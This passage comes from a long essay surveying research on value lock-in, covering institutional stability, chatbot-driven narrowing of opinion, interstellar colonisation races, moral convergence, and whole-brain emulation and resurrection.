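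Dai thought it was more useful to ask how much value lock-in would sacrifice than whether it was feasible. If the only reliable method gave up 99 percent of the universe's potential value, people with good values would have little reason to use it, but someone who cared only about staying in power might use it anyway. Finnveden broadly agreed that it was an open question whether a civilisation that wanted to keep thinking would reach the right answers. He guessed that a competent civilisation would usually succeed, because it could repeat the process under different conditions and have many different minds review each argument.

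### Why past governments fell

No government has lasted ten thousand years, so anyone who claims that values could last for millions needs to explain what would be different. Finnveden and colleagues consider four causes of past instability: invasion, succession, new technology and revolt.

Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before other countries defeated it, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies conquered it. Foreigners can also undermine a government without fighting. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet officials lost faith in communism partly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. AI alone would not remove these foreign threats, but they would disappear if a single institution had uncontested military and economic power over the whole world. Finnveden and colleagues call this a dominant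 institution, and they think the world could create one if enough powerful countries agreed to. If several powers remained, their rivalry could still change each one's values.

AI could remove the problem of succession more directly. Rulers die, and their successors often have different goals. Caplan considers this by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. An AI would not age, and the institution could restore it from a copy after an accident. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who uploaded his mind and filled the government, police and army with copies of himself. But an analysis by Sandberg suggested that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people didn't age, so something other than aging usually ends a dictator's rule first.

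New technology has changed values by changing which groups succeed and how ideas spread. Farming brought large numbers of people together and probably made them more willing to accept hierarchy, while the printing press helped spread Protestantism. This cause of change would disappear at technological maturity, when little would be left to invent. Finnveden and colleagues think it might matter much less even before then, because an institution far stronger than everyone else could survive an invention that gave its opponents a modest advantage.

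Revolts often succeed because soldiers or police join them or refuse to stop them. If aligned AI systems did those jobs, and also produced the institution's energy and goods, nobody could bring it down by refusing to work. The institution might also watch people constantly. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent chips that probably did at least as much computing as a human brain. At that price, giving every person on Earth a full-time AI observer would have cost about seven times the world's economic output. If the price fell a thousandfold, it would cost less than 1 percent of that output. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that a dominant institution would need this much surveillance. It might only have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or settling parts of space that it didn't control.

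An institution that could prevent a revolt could still let people change its policies by voting. MacAskill describes a more disturbing possibility, in which a dictator needs no surveillance because the government has designed its citizens, digital or biological, to approve of its rule.

### How long it might last

Ord estimated a risk of about one in 10,000 per century that a natural disaster will destroy humanity or permanently end civilisation. If that rate never changed, the chance of such a disaster within a million years would be about 63 percent. But asteroids and supervolcanoes mainly threaten people by filling the air with dust that blocks sunlight and kills crops. An AI civilisation with nuclear power and no need for food could survive that.

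Finnveden and colleagues are less sure about computer security. Copies are safe because they are independent, but a centralised world might use the same systems everywhere, so a single hack could damage them all at once. Aliens are the other threat that a dominant institution could not remove in advance. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson expects competition from grabby aliens in about a billion years, which rules out values lasting for ever but not for millions of years.

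An institution would not need all this protection at the start. MacAskill uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for a government that can probably stay in power for ten years and uses that time to secure itself for another 20, then another 40, and so on. Seventeen such periods would add up to about 1.3 million years. To be likely to last that long, the government would have to become more secure with each period. If its risk of losing power stayed at 5 percent per period, it would have a 42 percent chance of surviving all 17. If the risk started at 5 percent and halved each time, the chance would be about 90 percent.

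Some groups would have a reason to devote resources to preserving their values. People with saturating values gain little from extra resources once they have enough, so they could devote a large share to stability and lose little. People with linear values, who value each additional galaxy as much as the last, would want to make sure that nobody later misused the distant ones.

Finnveden and colleagues consider their arguments about storing values and preventing disruption solid, but they are less certain that AI systems would keep acting on those values. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but they can't show that they have found every possible source of drift. They are most confident about a civilisation that stays on Earth for millions of years, because it could prevent drift by stagnating. Lasting for trillions of years would require space travel and would allow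 time for unpredicted physical events. Setting aside the danger from aliens, they think it is more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years. They believe the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20 percent. These estimates concern whether such a society is possible, and the chance that anyone will build one is lower.

### Lock-in without a plan

Beliefs and values could also narrow without anyone trying to make them permanent. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) suggests that chatbots might cause this. A chatbot learns opinions from people and repeats them to its users, and its developers then train the next version on what those users write. The paper uses "lock-in" for a state in which a set of beliefs becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives dwindle.

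They first studied this with a mathematical model in which one AI and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number. Each person takes a series of imprecise measurements. The AI combines everyone's beliefs, giving each one a weight of λ₁, and announces the result. The people then give the announcement a weight of λ₂ and treat it as new evidence, although it already includes their own earlier opinions. The AI collects their updated beliefs, and the same opinions enter the total again. What happens depends on whether

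(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1.

If so, the repeated opinions make everyone's confidence grow exponentially, while new measurements arrive at only a steady rate. Later measurements never correct the errors in the early ones, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. Otherwise, everyone eventually finds the right answer. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to make the group settle on a wrong answer.

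The model assumes that people never realise the AI is repeating them. Qiu and colleagues mention forces that would counter the effect, including fact-checking and the tendency to give each opinion less weight in a larger group. Moral questions may also have no correct answers for a group to miss. In that case, the model suggests only that a group could become very confident in whatever its members happened to believe early on.

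Qiu and colleagues then used a small language model to simulate 100 people with opinions from an online debating forum. Another copy of the model read all the opinions and gave each person a summary, which the person treated as expert advice. On all four topics, the group moved close to one end of the range of opinion. On one topic, the group began divided, with an average near the middle of a scale from 0 to 1, and ended around 0.9. But the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the expert and gave them no new outside evidence, so real people might behave differently.

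For evidence from real people, they used WildChat, a collection of about 840,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT over about a year. They arranged the ideas in these conversations in a tree, with specific ideas on the branches and general ones near the trunk. Two ideas counted as more different if their branches met closer to the trunk. On this measure, the diversity of moral, political and religious ideas in people's messages fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

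Qiu and colleagues also checked whether the trend in diversity changed suddenly when a new version of a model replaced an old one. Diversity began to fall faster, or rise more slowly, after all three replacements they could study, though other measures of diversity gave less consistent results. They then followed the most active 1 percent of users, accounting for differences between individuals. All six measures showed a decline after new versions appeared, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. The researchers call the evidence preliminary and aren't certain what caused the declines. People may also bring a narrower range of moral and political topics to a chatbot without changing what they value.

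## Would competition or reflection change the values anyway?

The methods described so far for preserving values work best for an institution with no serious rivals. If many independent groups settle space, the overall mix of values could change even if each group keeps its own values perfectly, because some groups would spread faster than others. Suppose two groups start with equal territory and never change their values, but one expands by 1 percent a century and the other by 2 percent. After 100,000 years, the faster group would have about 19,000 times as much territory as the slower one.

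Robin Hanson, the economist behind the grabby aliens model, thinks this kind of selection will determine which preferences last. Hanson (2003) argued that only unified control over the universe could prevent it, in reply to a suggestion that advanced life naturally loses interest in spreading. Some groups might lose interest, but according to *The Great Filter*, colonists who travel too slowly, linger too long or choose not to replicate end up outnumbered by the rest.

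### Racing for unclaimed stars

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, worked out how such a race would go. In his model, colonists land a "seed" at a star, build up resources there, and launch more seeds. Nobody can enforce ownership of an unclaimed star, so whoever lands first gets it. Hanson assumes that colonists' values vary, that each colony acts on its own preferences, and that the race lasts long enough for selection to take effect. Ignoring competition for landing sites, the number of successful new colonies that each colony can expect to found is

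G = R / (C × A),

where R is the resources it has available for launching, C is the cost of a seed, and A is the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive the trip.

If each colony at the front of the expansion founded two others on average (G = 2), a group could leave each star a little sooner, or aim a little farther, and still keep up its numbers while founding fewer colonies. It would pull ahead and become the new front. Other groups could then overtake it in the same way, until G fell to 1. At that point, each colony at the front puts its wealth into seeds, and on average only one of them founds another colony. Sturdier seeds become very valuable. If one plain seed in a trillion survives the trip, a seed that faces half the danger per light year survives one time in a million, so it is worth a million plain ones.

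Selection also favours planning far ahead. Hanson finds that once the expansion settles into a steady wave, colonists have "infinite patience" about any investment whose returns keep up with the wave. They value a landing a million years from now as much as one today, provided it is equally close to the front. But they have little interest in what happens to a place after the front has passed.

Hanson compares the race to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched. Colonists use up the resources that support rapid growth, but extracting most of a star's mass or capturing most of its light may take too long to be worthwhile. The model therefore predicts large amounts of unused resources behind the front. A slower group could follow and use them, and at 79 percent of the racers' speed it could cover about half the volume they had (0.79³ ≈ 0.49). How much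 the race wastes depends partly on whether such a group exists, since colonists who kept the racers' preferences would only want to catch up with the front.

### The price of extra speed

A group that wants happy societies could expand the way the racers do until no unclaimed resources were left, and only then build those societies. Its probes would need extra instructions for this last step, but these would add only slightly to the software, star maps and engineering knowledge that every probe must carry. If the extra load hardly slowed the group down, it would lose very little.

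How much a small slowdown would reduce a group's share depends on how far the race runs. Suppose two groups start ten light years apart at the same time, travel at close to the speed of light, and keep every place they reach first. Simple geometry then gives the slower group's share.

| Speed disadvantage | Delay after 10 billion light years | What the slower group gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 100 million years | A region 1,000 light years across |
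| One part in a million | 10,000 years | A region 10 million light years across |
| One part in a billion | 10 years | About 3 percent of the reachable volume |
| One part in a trillion | 4 days | Nearly half |

Cosmic expansion limits how far groups can travel, so a speed disadvantage of one part in a trillion would not have time to matter. Luck with dust and collisions would probably matter more than the resulting four-day delay, which a group could cancel by launching four days earlier. Without a limit on travel, even the smallest disadvantage would eventually leave the slower group surrounded. Even with the limit, a group that was 1 percent slower would lose almost everything, so the important question is whether keeping up would use up what the group hoped to save.

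Small increases in speed require much more launch mass. For Armstrong and Sandberg's fission rocket, going from 50 to 51 percent of light speed raises the launch mass by 40 percent, and going from 50 to 60 percent multiplies it by 37. Under their plan to launch directly from the solar system, however, even the launch at 60 percent would take only about two days of the swarm's output, instead of half an hour, and would reach 73 percent more volume. A patient group could burn the entire solar system to match its rivals and lose only one of the stars within its reach.

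The patient group loses more if probes must refuel on the way and the fastest strategy is to burn each galaxy to reach the next. It would have to burn galaxies too, but it could stop burning them near the edge of the reachable universe, where there is nowhere further to go. Seven eighths of the volume within a given range lies in the outer half of the radius, so a group that burned everything in the inner half and nothing beyond it would keep most of what it reached. It would lose nearly everything only if it had to burn the outer galaxies as well to keep up.

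The number of stops also affects how much selection can happen. *Space races* points out that Hanson's colonists make short trips, which gives evolution many generations to act on. Long-range settlement has few generations and uses limited resources, although nobody designed that plan for maximum speed and competition might change it. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that two or three generations of probes are enough to fill the reachable universe. If that is right, and if computers copy their instructions far more accurately than animals copy genes, new racing values may have little opportunity to appear. Those values could still be present from the start if someone launched probes whose only goal was to spread.

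### Rivals who like the race

The strategy-stealing assumption, named by Paul Christiano, is that groups with good values can copy whatever works for their rivals. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined it in a July 2025 talk, published as *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*. He separates two problems that people often treat as one. The first is an ordinary arms race, in which every side would prefer to spend less on weapons and so has a reason to agree on limits. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that better technology will make such agreements easier.

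The other problem is a rival that wants the race for its own sake, which Carlsmith calls a "locust". A group that wanted to fill the universe with paperclips would rather not burn a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, so it would welcome a deal to slow down. Locusts would refuse the deal because they like burning galaxies.

Carlsmith lists other ways good values might be a handicap. A group might refuse to lie or to use strategies that involve suffering, or it might have fragile humans to protect. It might spend resources on preventing value drift while its rivals let their successors' values change freely. Some bad values might also be more persuasive. Copying the winning strategy doesn't help a group that objects to the strategy itself.

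One remedy is to stop locusts from being created or growing powerful. This would take a lot of foresight and control, and whoever had that control might use it to impose tyranny or end all experimentation. Carlsmith still thinks the best futures would probably require a lot of foresight and control. A civilisation that restrained itself could also lose to alien locusts, though he guesses that life is too rare for us to meet any.

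He isn't sure how bad a world of locusts would be. The locusts would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships and solve new problems, and if consciousness comes with any sufficiently sophisticated mind, they would be conscious. Their world might also be as varied as an ecosystem. But he doesn't want to risk unlimited competition, because he finds it plausible that it would be terrible.

### Whether competition could produce kindness

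The AI researcher Beren Millidge gave a more hopeful account of competition in a December 2025 talk. He pointed out that intense competition produced humans and their capacity for friendship and love. Animals that cooperate can defeat animals that don't, and anger at cheats helps keep cooperation going. Competition doesn't always produce a single winning type. When one species becomes common, others do better by specialising against it, which is one reason even plankton are so diverse.

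Millidge gives conditions for competition to produce values that people would recognise. Many agents must have roughly equal power, so that a coalition can restrain any one of them. They must gain from working together, communicate well, and remember how others have behaved. Cheating must be possible, since many human values exist to discourage it. The agents must also be unable to calculate exactly when cheating would benefit them, because otherwise they would have no use for general rules such as "don't steal".

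A standard example from game theory shows why memory matters. Two agents each score 3 points a round if they both cooperate and 1 if neither does. An agent that cheats a cooperator gets 5 points, but the victim never cooperates with it again. If each round has a chance p of being followed by another, cooperating for ever scores 3/(1 − p) on average, and cheating in the first round scores 5 + p/(1 − p). Cooperating scores at least as well if p is at least one half. AI systems that lived for ever and forgot nothing could easily meet this condition with their neighbours, but colonies in distant galaxies might never deal with each other twice, and then cheating would score more.

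Millidge is unsure whether AI systems would meet the other conditions. One system might become stronger than all the others combined. The systems might read each other's minds so well that cheating became impossible, or merge into a single large mind instead of trading. He expects any merged mind to have values that most of its members could accept, because otherwise they would have had no reason to join.

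Readers of the talk doubted that any of this would help people. Competing AI systems might develop trust and loyalty among themselves without extending either to humans, who would have little to offer them. One reader compared them to companies, which have reputations and keep agreements, and said that a world containing only companies would be dead. This objection seems right, if incomplete. Millidge's argument gives a reason to expect cooperation among agents of similar strength, and people in his scenario would be much weaker than the AI systems. He suggests connecting human brains directly to AI systems to keep people involved, but admits he has no good answer to what humanity should do.

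### How selection might end

In the Forethought essay *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill argues that the forces behind historical change may soon stop. He compares history to a roulette wheel, which spins unpredictably but always comes to rest.

Some of MacAskill's reasons concern people's control over the future. Rulers who no longer aged would have a selfish reason to keep power indefinitely. They could also choose the values of the AI systems and perhaps the children who came after them. Max Planck suggested that science advances because older scientists die and younger ones replace them. MacAskill thinks moral progress may work similarly. If it does, designing successors to agree with us would end it.

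People might even be able to make their own beliefs permanent. A religious zealot could remove their capacity for doubt, and others might give in to social pressure to make themselves loyal to a political party for good. Some changes would remove any reason to reverse them, such as choosing to want to obey a teacher and to go on wanting it.

MacAskill also expects less outside disruption, because disruptive inventions would end at technological maturity and superintelligent forecasting would help rulers avoid mistakes. Rivals could still fight. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* asked whether immortal institutions with conflicting values would battle until one had destroyed the others, which would be natural selection on a longer timescale.

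MacAskill's answer would be defence dominance, where holding territory requires far fewer resources than seizing it. In the past, new weapons have always ended such periods, as they did for castles and trenches, but at technological maturity there would be none left to invent. If star systems were easy enough to defend, even a weak group could keep its stars for ever, and any later trades would start from the original division.

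The more an attacker can concentrate its forces, the larger the advantage a defender would need. If attacking takes ten times the resources that defending does, a star system could hold off an equally rich neighbour with a tenth of its resources. But if the attacker could gather the output of a thousand stars against one, the defender would need an advantage of more than a thousand to one, even if it used everything it had. Travel between stars would slow such an attack and increase the resources it needs, but nobody knows by how much. Carlsmith says people often tell him they are confident that defence will win in space, and he is surprised that anyone could be confident about this.

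Defence dominance would also give groups more reason to race for unclaimed stars, because whoever arrived first would keep them. The selection Hanson describes could therefore operate during settlement and have permanent results, unless the groups had agreed beforehand on who would get what.

A point of no return might come before any of these technologies exists, because a government could use each secure period to gain a longer one. MacAskill calls this lock-in escape velocity. The government's aims could also expand, from staying in office to making particular laws permanent. MacAskill thinks the founders of the United States may already have influenced the distant future. They would have done so if the country were first to develop superintelligence and then used AGI to enforce institutions based on the liberal ideas in its constitution.

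### Do all effects wash out?

Many people who care about the distant future think that the effects of nearly everything we do will eventually fade. They usually make an exception for preventing extinction, because extinction is permanent. MacAskill replies that preventing extinction is less of an exception than it seems. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. He also gives about even odds that aliens would settle this part of the universe if nobody from Earth did.

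If each chance is one half and the two are independent, the region would have only a 25 percent chance of staying empty. If any replacement would be as good as humanity, preventing extinction is then worth a quarter of what it first appears to be. To value it more highly, we would have to judge that a human civilisation would be better than the alternatives.

An AI that took over would probably build a civilisation of its own, so judging a takeover also means comparing the value of different civilisations. MacAskill argues that anyone willing to call the AI's civilisation worse than a human one can't dismiss as unknowable whether the world would be better with the United States or China permanently in charge. Someone could reply that human futures resemble each other far more than any of them resembles an AI's, but he thinks human futures probably vary a great deal in value. His argument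 shows that events other than extinction could have equally lasting effects, though it is harder to establish which of those effects would be good.

MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly because of events other than extinction or AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. This fall would reduce the standard deviation by only about 18 percent, so even if he is right, much of the future would probably still be undecided in 2100. The estimate is a personal judgement, not the output of a model, and he says he isn't confident that the events behind it will happen.

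### Would careful thinkers end up agreeing?

Values could also change if people reflected on them for longer. If everyone who reflected carefully reached the same conclusions, it might matter little who won the race, as long as the winners kept reflecting. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse report that a surprising number of readers of their drafts believed something like this, even if a dictator ruled the world.

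People already agree on a great deal, which is one reason for optimism. Nearly everyone values health, wealth and freedom, and many moral disputes are really about facts. But MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that health and wealth are useful for almost any goal. Someone who wants pleasure and someone who wants people's preferences satisfied would both cure malaria. With the resources of a galaxy, the first might build minds in a uniform state of bliss, which the second might consider nearly worthless. People also haven't reflected much yet, so their views may still diverge. Two people who walk from the same spot in slightly different directions are close together after ten metres but could be far apart after 100 miles.

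Past moral progress is weaker evidence than it looks that values will keep improving. Modern people approve of the trend towards modern values because those values shaped them. If another country had industrialised first, the trend might have been different. Past progress also depended on mistreated groups demanding better treatment. Some groups, such as chickens, can't do that, and a company could design digital workers that never complained.

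Greater wealth might shift people's spending towards moral goals, because private wants tend to level off. Current evidence for this is poor. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn roughly $800 billion a year at 5 percent, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 percent of those earnings. Patient people might also come to control more of the world by saving while others spend, and altruists may be especially willing to save. But misers and fanatics can be just as patient, as can Hanson's racers.

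MacAskill and Moorhouse then consider whether there are moral facts. If moral realism is true, some moral claims are correct whatever anyone thinks of them, so good reasoning could lead everyone to the same beliefs. But the correct view might strike most people as bizarre, and even if they came to believe it, they might not act on it. Many people already believe they ought to give more to charity and don't. If moral beliefs always motivated people to act, those who liked their lives as they were would have a reason to avoid learning the truth.

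If there are no such facts, what is good might depend on what each person would want after ideal reflection. People would then be more willing to act on their conclusions but less likely to reach the same ones. Humans start with similar brains and needs, so we might expect more agreement among humans than between humans and aliens. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that this similarity is enough to make people's values converge. Even two people who wanted to maximise pleasure would have to agree on which experiences are best, including many that no one has ever had, and on which physical structures produce them.

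Suppose the best use of a galaxy depends on 20 questions, and two careful thinkers have a 90 percent chance of agreeing on each. If the questions are independent, they have about a 12 percent chance of agreeing on all 20. Small disagreements might not matter much, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think many would, because they believe only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best. Someone who thinks many futures would be nearly as good as the best has less reason to worry about them.

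### Asking what people would want

In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed making the results of human reflection a superintelligence's goal, an approach he called coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. It would act where these extrapolated wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted. The programmers would not need to know the right values in advance or impose their own.

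They would still have to specify how the AI should extrapolate, and different methods could give different answers. For example, in a puzzle from the philosopher Derek Parfit, someone believes that adding people whose lives are worth living never makes a world worse, and that a world improves if the same people become both happier in total and more equal. They also believe that 10 billion people with wonderful lives are better than 20 billion with fairly good ones.

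Suppose 10 billion people have wonderful lives, each with a happiness of 100. According to the first belief, adding 10 billion people with a happiness of 10 makes the world no worse. Moving all 20 billion to 60 then raises the total and makes everyone equally happy, which is an improvement by the second belief. The final world must therefore be better than the original, which contradicts the third belief.

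The person has to give something up, and they can't work out what just by learning more facts. An AI that gave more weight to simple principles might drop the belief about wonderful lives and fill a galaxy with as many fairly happy people as it could support. One that gave more weight to intuitions about particular cases might keep that belief and create fewer, happier people. MacAskill and Moorhouse list similar choices, such as which arguments should count as persuasive and how far someone's values may move from where they began. They add that if each person should reflect in the way they now prefer, people will make these choices differently too.

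To combine many people's wishes, the programmers would have to decide whose to include, whether to count animals and digital people, and how much agreement the AI needed before acting. If it needed everyone's consent, one person's extrapolated self could stop it from using a galaxy, but if it needed only a simple majority, it could use the galaxy in a way that billions of people would hate. People might also reject the answer. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that many would find their own idealised selves undesirably alien, and that explaining the reasons might not help, just as it would be hard to persuade a Sumerian priest that online privacy matters.

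## Could human life continue in simulated or recreated environments?

An AI or government that wanted human life to continue would have to choose a form for it. People living on planets need far more energy than people in some of the proposed alternatives, so even a generous AI or government that controlled the stars might prefer one of those. The alternatives differ in what they would preserve.

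Living people could move into virtual worlds while their bodies stayed somewhere safe and machines supplied what they saw, heard and felt. Their own brains would keep working, so this would preserve the people themselves until they died, though it might greatly change how they lived.

Machines could also scan people's brains and store the results. A stored scan is only information about a person until someone runs it as a simulation. Philosophers disagree about whether running it would bring the person back.

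Another proposal is to rebuild people or whole societies from records such as letters, videos and DNA. This could preserve a way of life, for example that of a fishing village with its language and songs, though the villagers would probably be new people who resembled the old ones.

Physical habitats that copy Earth would also preserve a kind of life. They could be huge rotating shells with soil, rivers and weather inside. People could move there or be born there, and nobody would need a theory of how minds relate to computers to know that these people were alive.

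### From a brain to a program

Whole-brain emulation is the basis of the second proposal and of many versions of the third. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) set out a plan for it in *Whole Brain Emulation*, after a workshop in Oxford. To scan a brain, the first step, technicians would preserve it chemically, cut it into very thin slices, which destroys it, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Most people at the workshop thought the images would have to show details of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, because the thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across.

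Software would then trace every neuron through the images from slice to slice, find the synapses where neurons connect, identify each cell's type, and estimate how strongly each synapse acts. Finally, a computer would run the resulting model, updating every neuron and synapse thousands of times a second, while other programs simulated a body and its surroundings.

Emulating a brain wouldn't require understanding how it produces thought, just as someone can copy a book in a language they can't read. But it would require what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that at some level of detail, a simple rule can replace everything smaller. Computers have such a level, since we can predict what a program will do without following individual electrons, but turbulent water doesn't. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation won't work if brains lack one too.

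They thought a human emulation should be possible before 2050 if it had to model only the electrical behaviour of small parts of neurons. They expected the main obstacles to be computing power and money for scanning. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) report that computers have improved enough for a single graphics processor to simulate an insect's whole nervous system, and that the more fundamental problem is now a lack of data about real brains.

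As of September 2025, researchers had complete wiring diagrams only for small animals, including a worm and the adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons. They had mapped one cubic millimetre of mouse brain, or 0.2 percent of the whole brain. The largest human sample was also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 percent of a brain, and people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. The cost of mapping a neuron had fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 for young zebrafish. At $100 each, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion to map, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace.

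A wiring diagram also leaves out much of what a brain does. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2024 model of the fruit fly with more than 127,000 neurons, which correctly predicted how some of them respond during feeding and grooming. Its builders adjusted only one number, the overall strength of the synapses. But the model's neurons were silent unless stimulated, and it left out most of the chemical signals that change how a brain behaves from hour to hour. Adding such details is hard, partly because different settings can produce the same activity. A model that matches every recording may still work differently from the real brain and fail in a new situation.

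This is a long way from emulating a person, but it seems that a technologically mature civilisation could overcome the remaining obstacles, provided that scale separation holds.

### How many people a star could support

Estimates of the computation a human mind needs vary enormously. Arbital's figure is 10^16 operations a second, assuming 100 billion neurons with 1,000 synapses each and 100 operations per synapse per second. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate 10^18 for a model that follows the signals neurons send each other. A model of the neurons' electrical behaviour would need 10^22, because it would divide them into 10^15 compartments and perform 1,000 operations on each compartment 10,000 times a second.

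At the Landauer limit, a star like the Sun could power about 1.3 × 10^47 bit erasures a second at 300 K. In the table, each operation is assumed to require one erasure. Each living body in a virtual world is assumed to need 100 watts of food, and crops are assumed to turn 1 percent of the light they receive into food.

| Form of life | Power per person | People per Sun-like star |
|---|---|---|
| Habitat with as much sunlight per person as Earth has now | 22 million watts | 1.7 × 10^19 |
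| Living body in a virtual world | 10,000 watts | 4 × 10^22 |
| Emulation at 10^22 operations a second | 29 watts | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| Emulation at 10^18 operations a second | 0.003 watts | 1.3 × 10^29 |
| Emulation at 10^16 operations a second | 0.00003 watts | 1.3 × 10^31 |

The habitats would probably run short of matter as well. If builders took apart all four rocky planets, including Earth, each of the 1.7 × 10^19 people would get about 700 tonnes for walls, soil, water and air.

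The figures for emulations are much less certain than those for living people. The assumption of one bit erasure per operation is optimistic for present designs, though reversible computers might do better. Arbital's estimate of 10^42 operations a second for a whole star would support only 10^26 people, at 10^16 operations a second each. The entry gives "at minimum" 10^25.

The level of detail in the emulation matters even more. A living brain uses about 20 watts, so an emulation running at 10^22 operations a second would need more power than the brain it copied, even on a perfect computer. If an emulation had to simulate every molecule, which Sandberg and Bostrom estimate would take 10^43 operations a second, a star could power about 13,000 emulated people.

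Running simulated people more slowly would let a star support more of them without increasing the total amount of experience. At a tenth of normal speed, a star could support ten times as many people, but each would experience only a tenth as much per year. Total years of experience are therefore a better measure of how much life there is than the number of people.

### The cost of somewhere to live

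An emulation with no surroundings would be like a person with no senses. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish between an adequate environment, which gives the mind enough input to function, and a convincing one, which is hard to tell from reality. In 2008 they thought video-game software was probably already good enough to create an adequate environment. People might adapt to one but would probably find it confining, and they might have to learn to walk again in an unfamiliar body.

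Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a convincing environment for all the senses would take several hundred trillion operations a second. A detailed body would add about a hundred trillion. If the two together took 6 × 10^14 operations a second, they would add 6 percent to the computation needed for the least demanding emulation in the table, and 0.06 percent to that needed for an emulation running at 10^18 operations a second.

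The simulation would need little computing power because it would include what a person perceives and leave out most of the rest. The image would need to be sharp only at the centre of the person's gaze. It could also be inaccurate, since people don't notice when an object's length changes by 20 percent unless they are paying attention to it, and may miss a change of 3 percent even then. Some shortcuts are unavoidable because, as Vidal (2008) points out in *The Future of Scientific Simulations*, a complete model of the universe would be as complex as the universe and could not run any faster.

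Leaving details out of a simulation becomes harder when its residents investigate their surroundings. Someone who puts a letter in a drawer expects to find it there ten years later, so the computer has to store it. Someone with a microscope expects to see cells in a leaf, and a friend who looks at the same leaf must see the same cells. The computer could generate these details when somebody looked and then store them. But residents who did experiments would learn only about the software, unless they had instruments in the outside world.

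Animals are a more difficult case because a rabbit with a mind of its own needs an emulated brain, while one that exists only as an image needs almost no computation. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a mouse has 0.1 percent as many synapses as a human, a cat 3 percent and a macaque 14 percent. If computation rises in proportion to the number of synapses, emulating a thousand mice in a wood would take as much computation as emulating the person walking through it. A wood with only images of animals would take less, but it would contain no animals when nobody was there. Many people wouldn't mind, but someone who values wild places because they carry on without us would lose what they value.

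### Rebuilding people from what they left behind

Most people who have ever lived died before anyone could scan their brains, so a future civilisation that wanted them back would have to work from records. The obvious approach is to train a language model on those records. A developer can already do this crudely with somebody's diary, and the model will imitate the writer's style and opinions. Zanichelli and colleagues use this example to show how an imitation differs from an emulation. If you ask the model about a childhood holiday that the diary doesn't mention, it will probably make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would remember the holiday or know that it had forgotten.

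How much is missing depends on how much information a person's mind holds. One of the lowest figures that Sandberg and Bostrom list comes from the psychologist Thomas Landauer (not the physicist behind the Landauer limit), who estimated from memory experiments that people retain about 10^9 bits over a lifetime. A diary of 500 words a day for 60 years would contain 11 million words, or very roughly 10^8 bits once a computer has compressed the text. Even if every bit described a different memory, nine tenths of what the person retained would be missing. The diary would then fit 2 to the power of 900 million possible minds, a number with about 270 million digits.

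No civilisation could simulate them all. On the most favourable figure in the table, a civilisation with 4 × 10^20 stars could simulate about 5 × 10^51 people at a time.

A superintelligence trying to recreate someone from the past could use photographs, relatives' DNA and other people's memories as well as a diary, and it might be very good at inferring missing details from them. But much of the evidence is gone for good. Light that left Earth in 1900 carried away some trace of what people were doing outdoors, and no probe can ever catch up with it. When a letter burns, the smoke and heat soon mix with everything around them.

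Many of the candidates would differ only in trivial ways, and a family might be happy with any of them. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a test in which people who knew someone try to tell the emulation from the original. A reconstructed grandmother could pass this test even if her private thoughts were all wrong, because the records used to build her would include her family's memories of her, and nobody left alive would know what she had privately thought.

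Rebuilding a kind of life takes less information than rebuilding a person. Gould (2022), in *Exploration of M31 via Black-Hole Slingshots and the "Intergalactic Imperative"*, proposes to settle the Andromeda galaxy this way. A spacecraft would swing past a black hole at the centre of the Milky Way and leave at a tenth of the speed of light. The manoeuvre would pull a human brain out of shape, so the ship would carry data instead of people. About 70 million years after leaving Earth, it would use stored DNA sequences and local materials to start a colony.

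Gould assumes that people will learn to recreate humans from DNA within the next few million years, but offers no design. Even then, a person recreated this way would lack the original's memories and be a different person, just as identical twins are different people despite sharing DNA. The first children would have no human parents, so machines would have to decide which of Earth's cultures to pass on and teach the children to speak.

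### Tipler's universal resurrection

If computing power were infinite, a civilisation could recreate everyone who ever lived, even without good records, by running every possible human mind. The physicist Frank Tipler proposed this kind of resurrection in his book *The Physics of Immortality* (1994). *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (Tipler, 2007) restates the physics that would make this computing power possible.

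Tipler's theory requires the universe to stop expanding and collapse to a single final state, which he calls the Omega Point. As the universe shrank, its gravitational energy, which is negative, would fall without limit. Total energy would stay the same, so the energy available to life would grow without limit. Life would have to steer the collapse so that light could cross the whole universe infinitely many times before the end. Minds that ran ever faster could have infinitely many experiences in the finite time remaining.

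Observations show that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, which counts against Tipler's theory. He accepts that if the acceleration continues forever, intelligent life will eventually die out and his theory is false. In the standard model of cosmology it does continue forever, which leaves any civilisation with a finite amount of energy and a finite number of computations.

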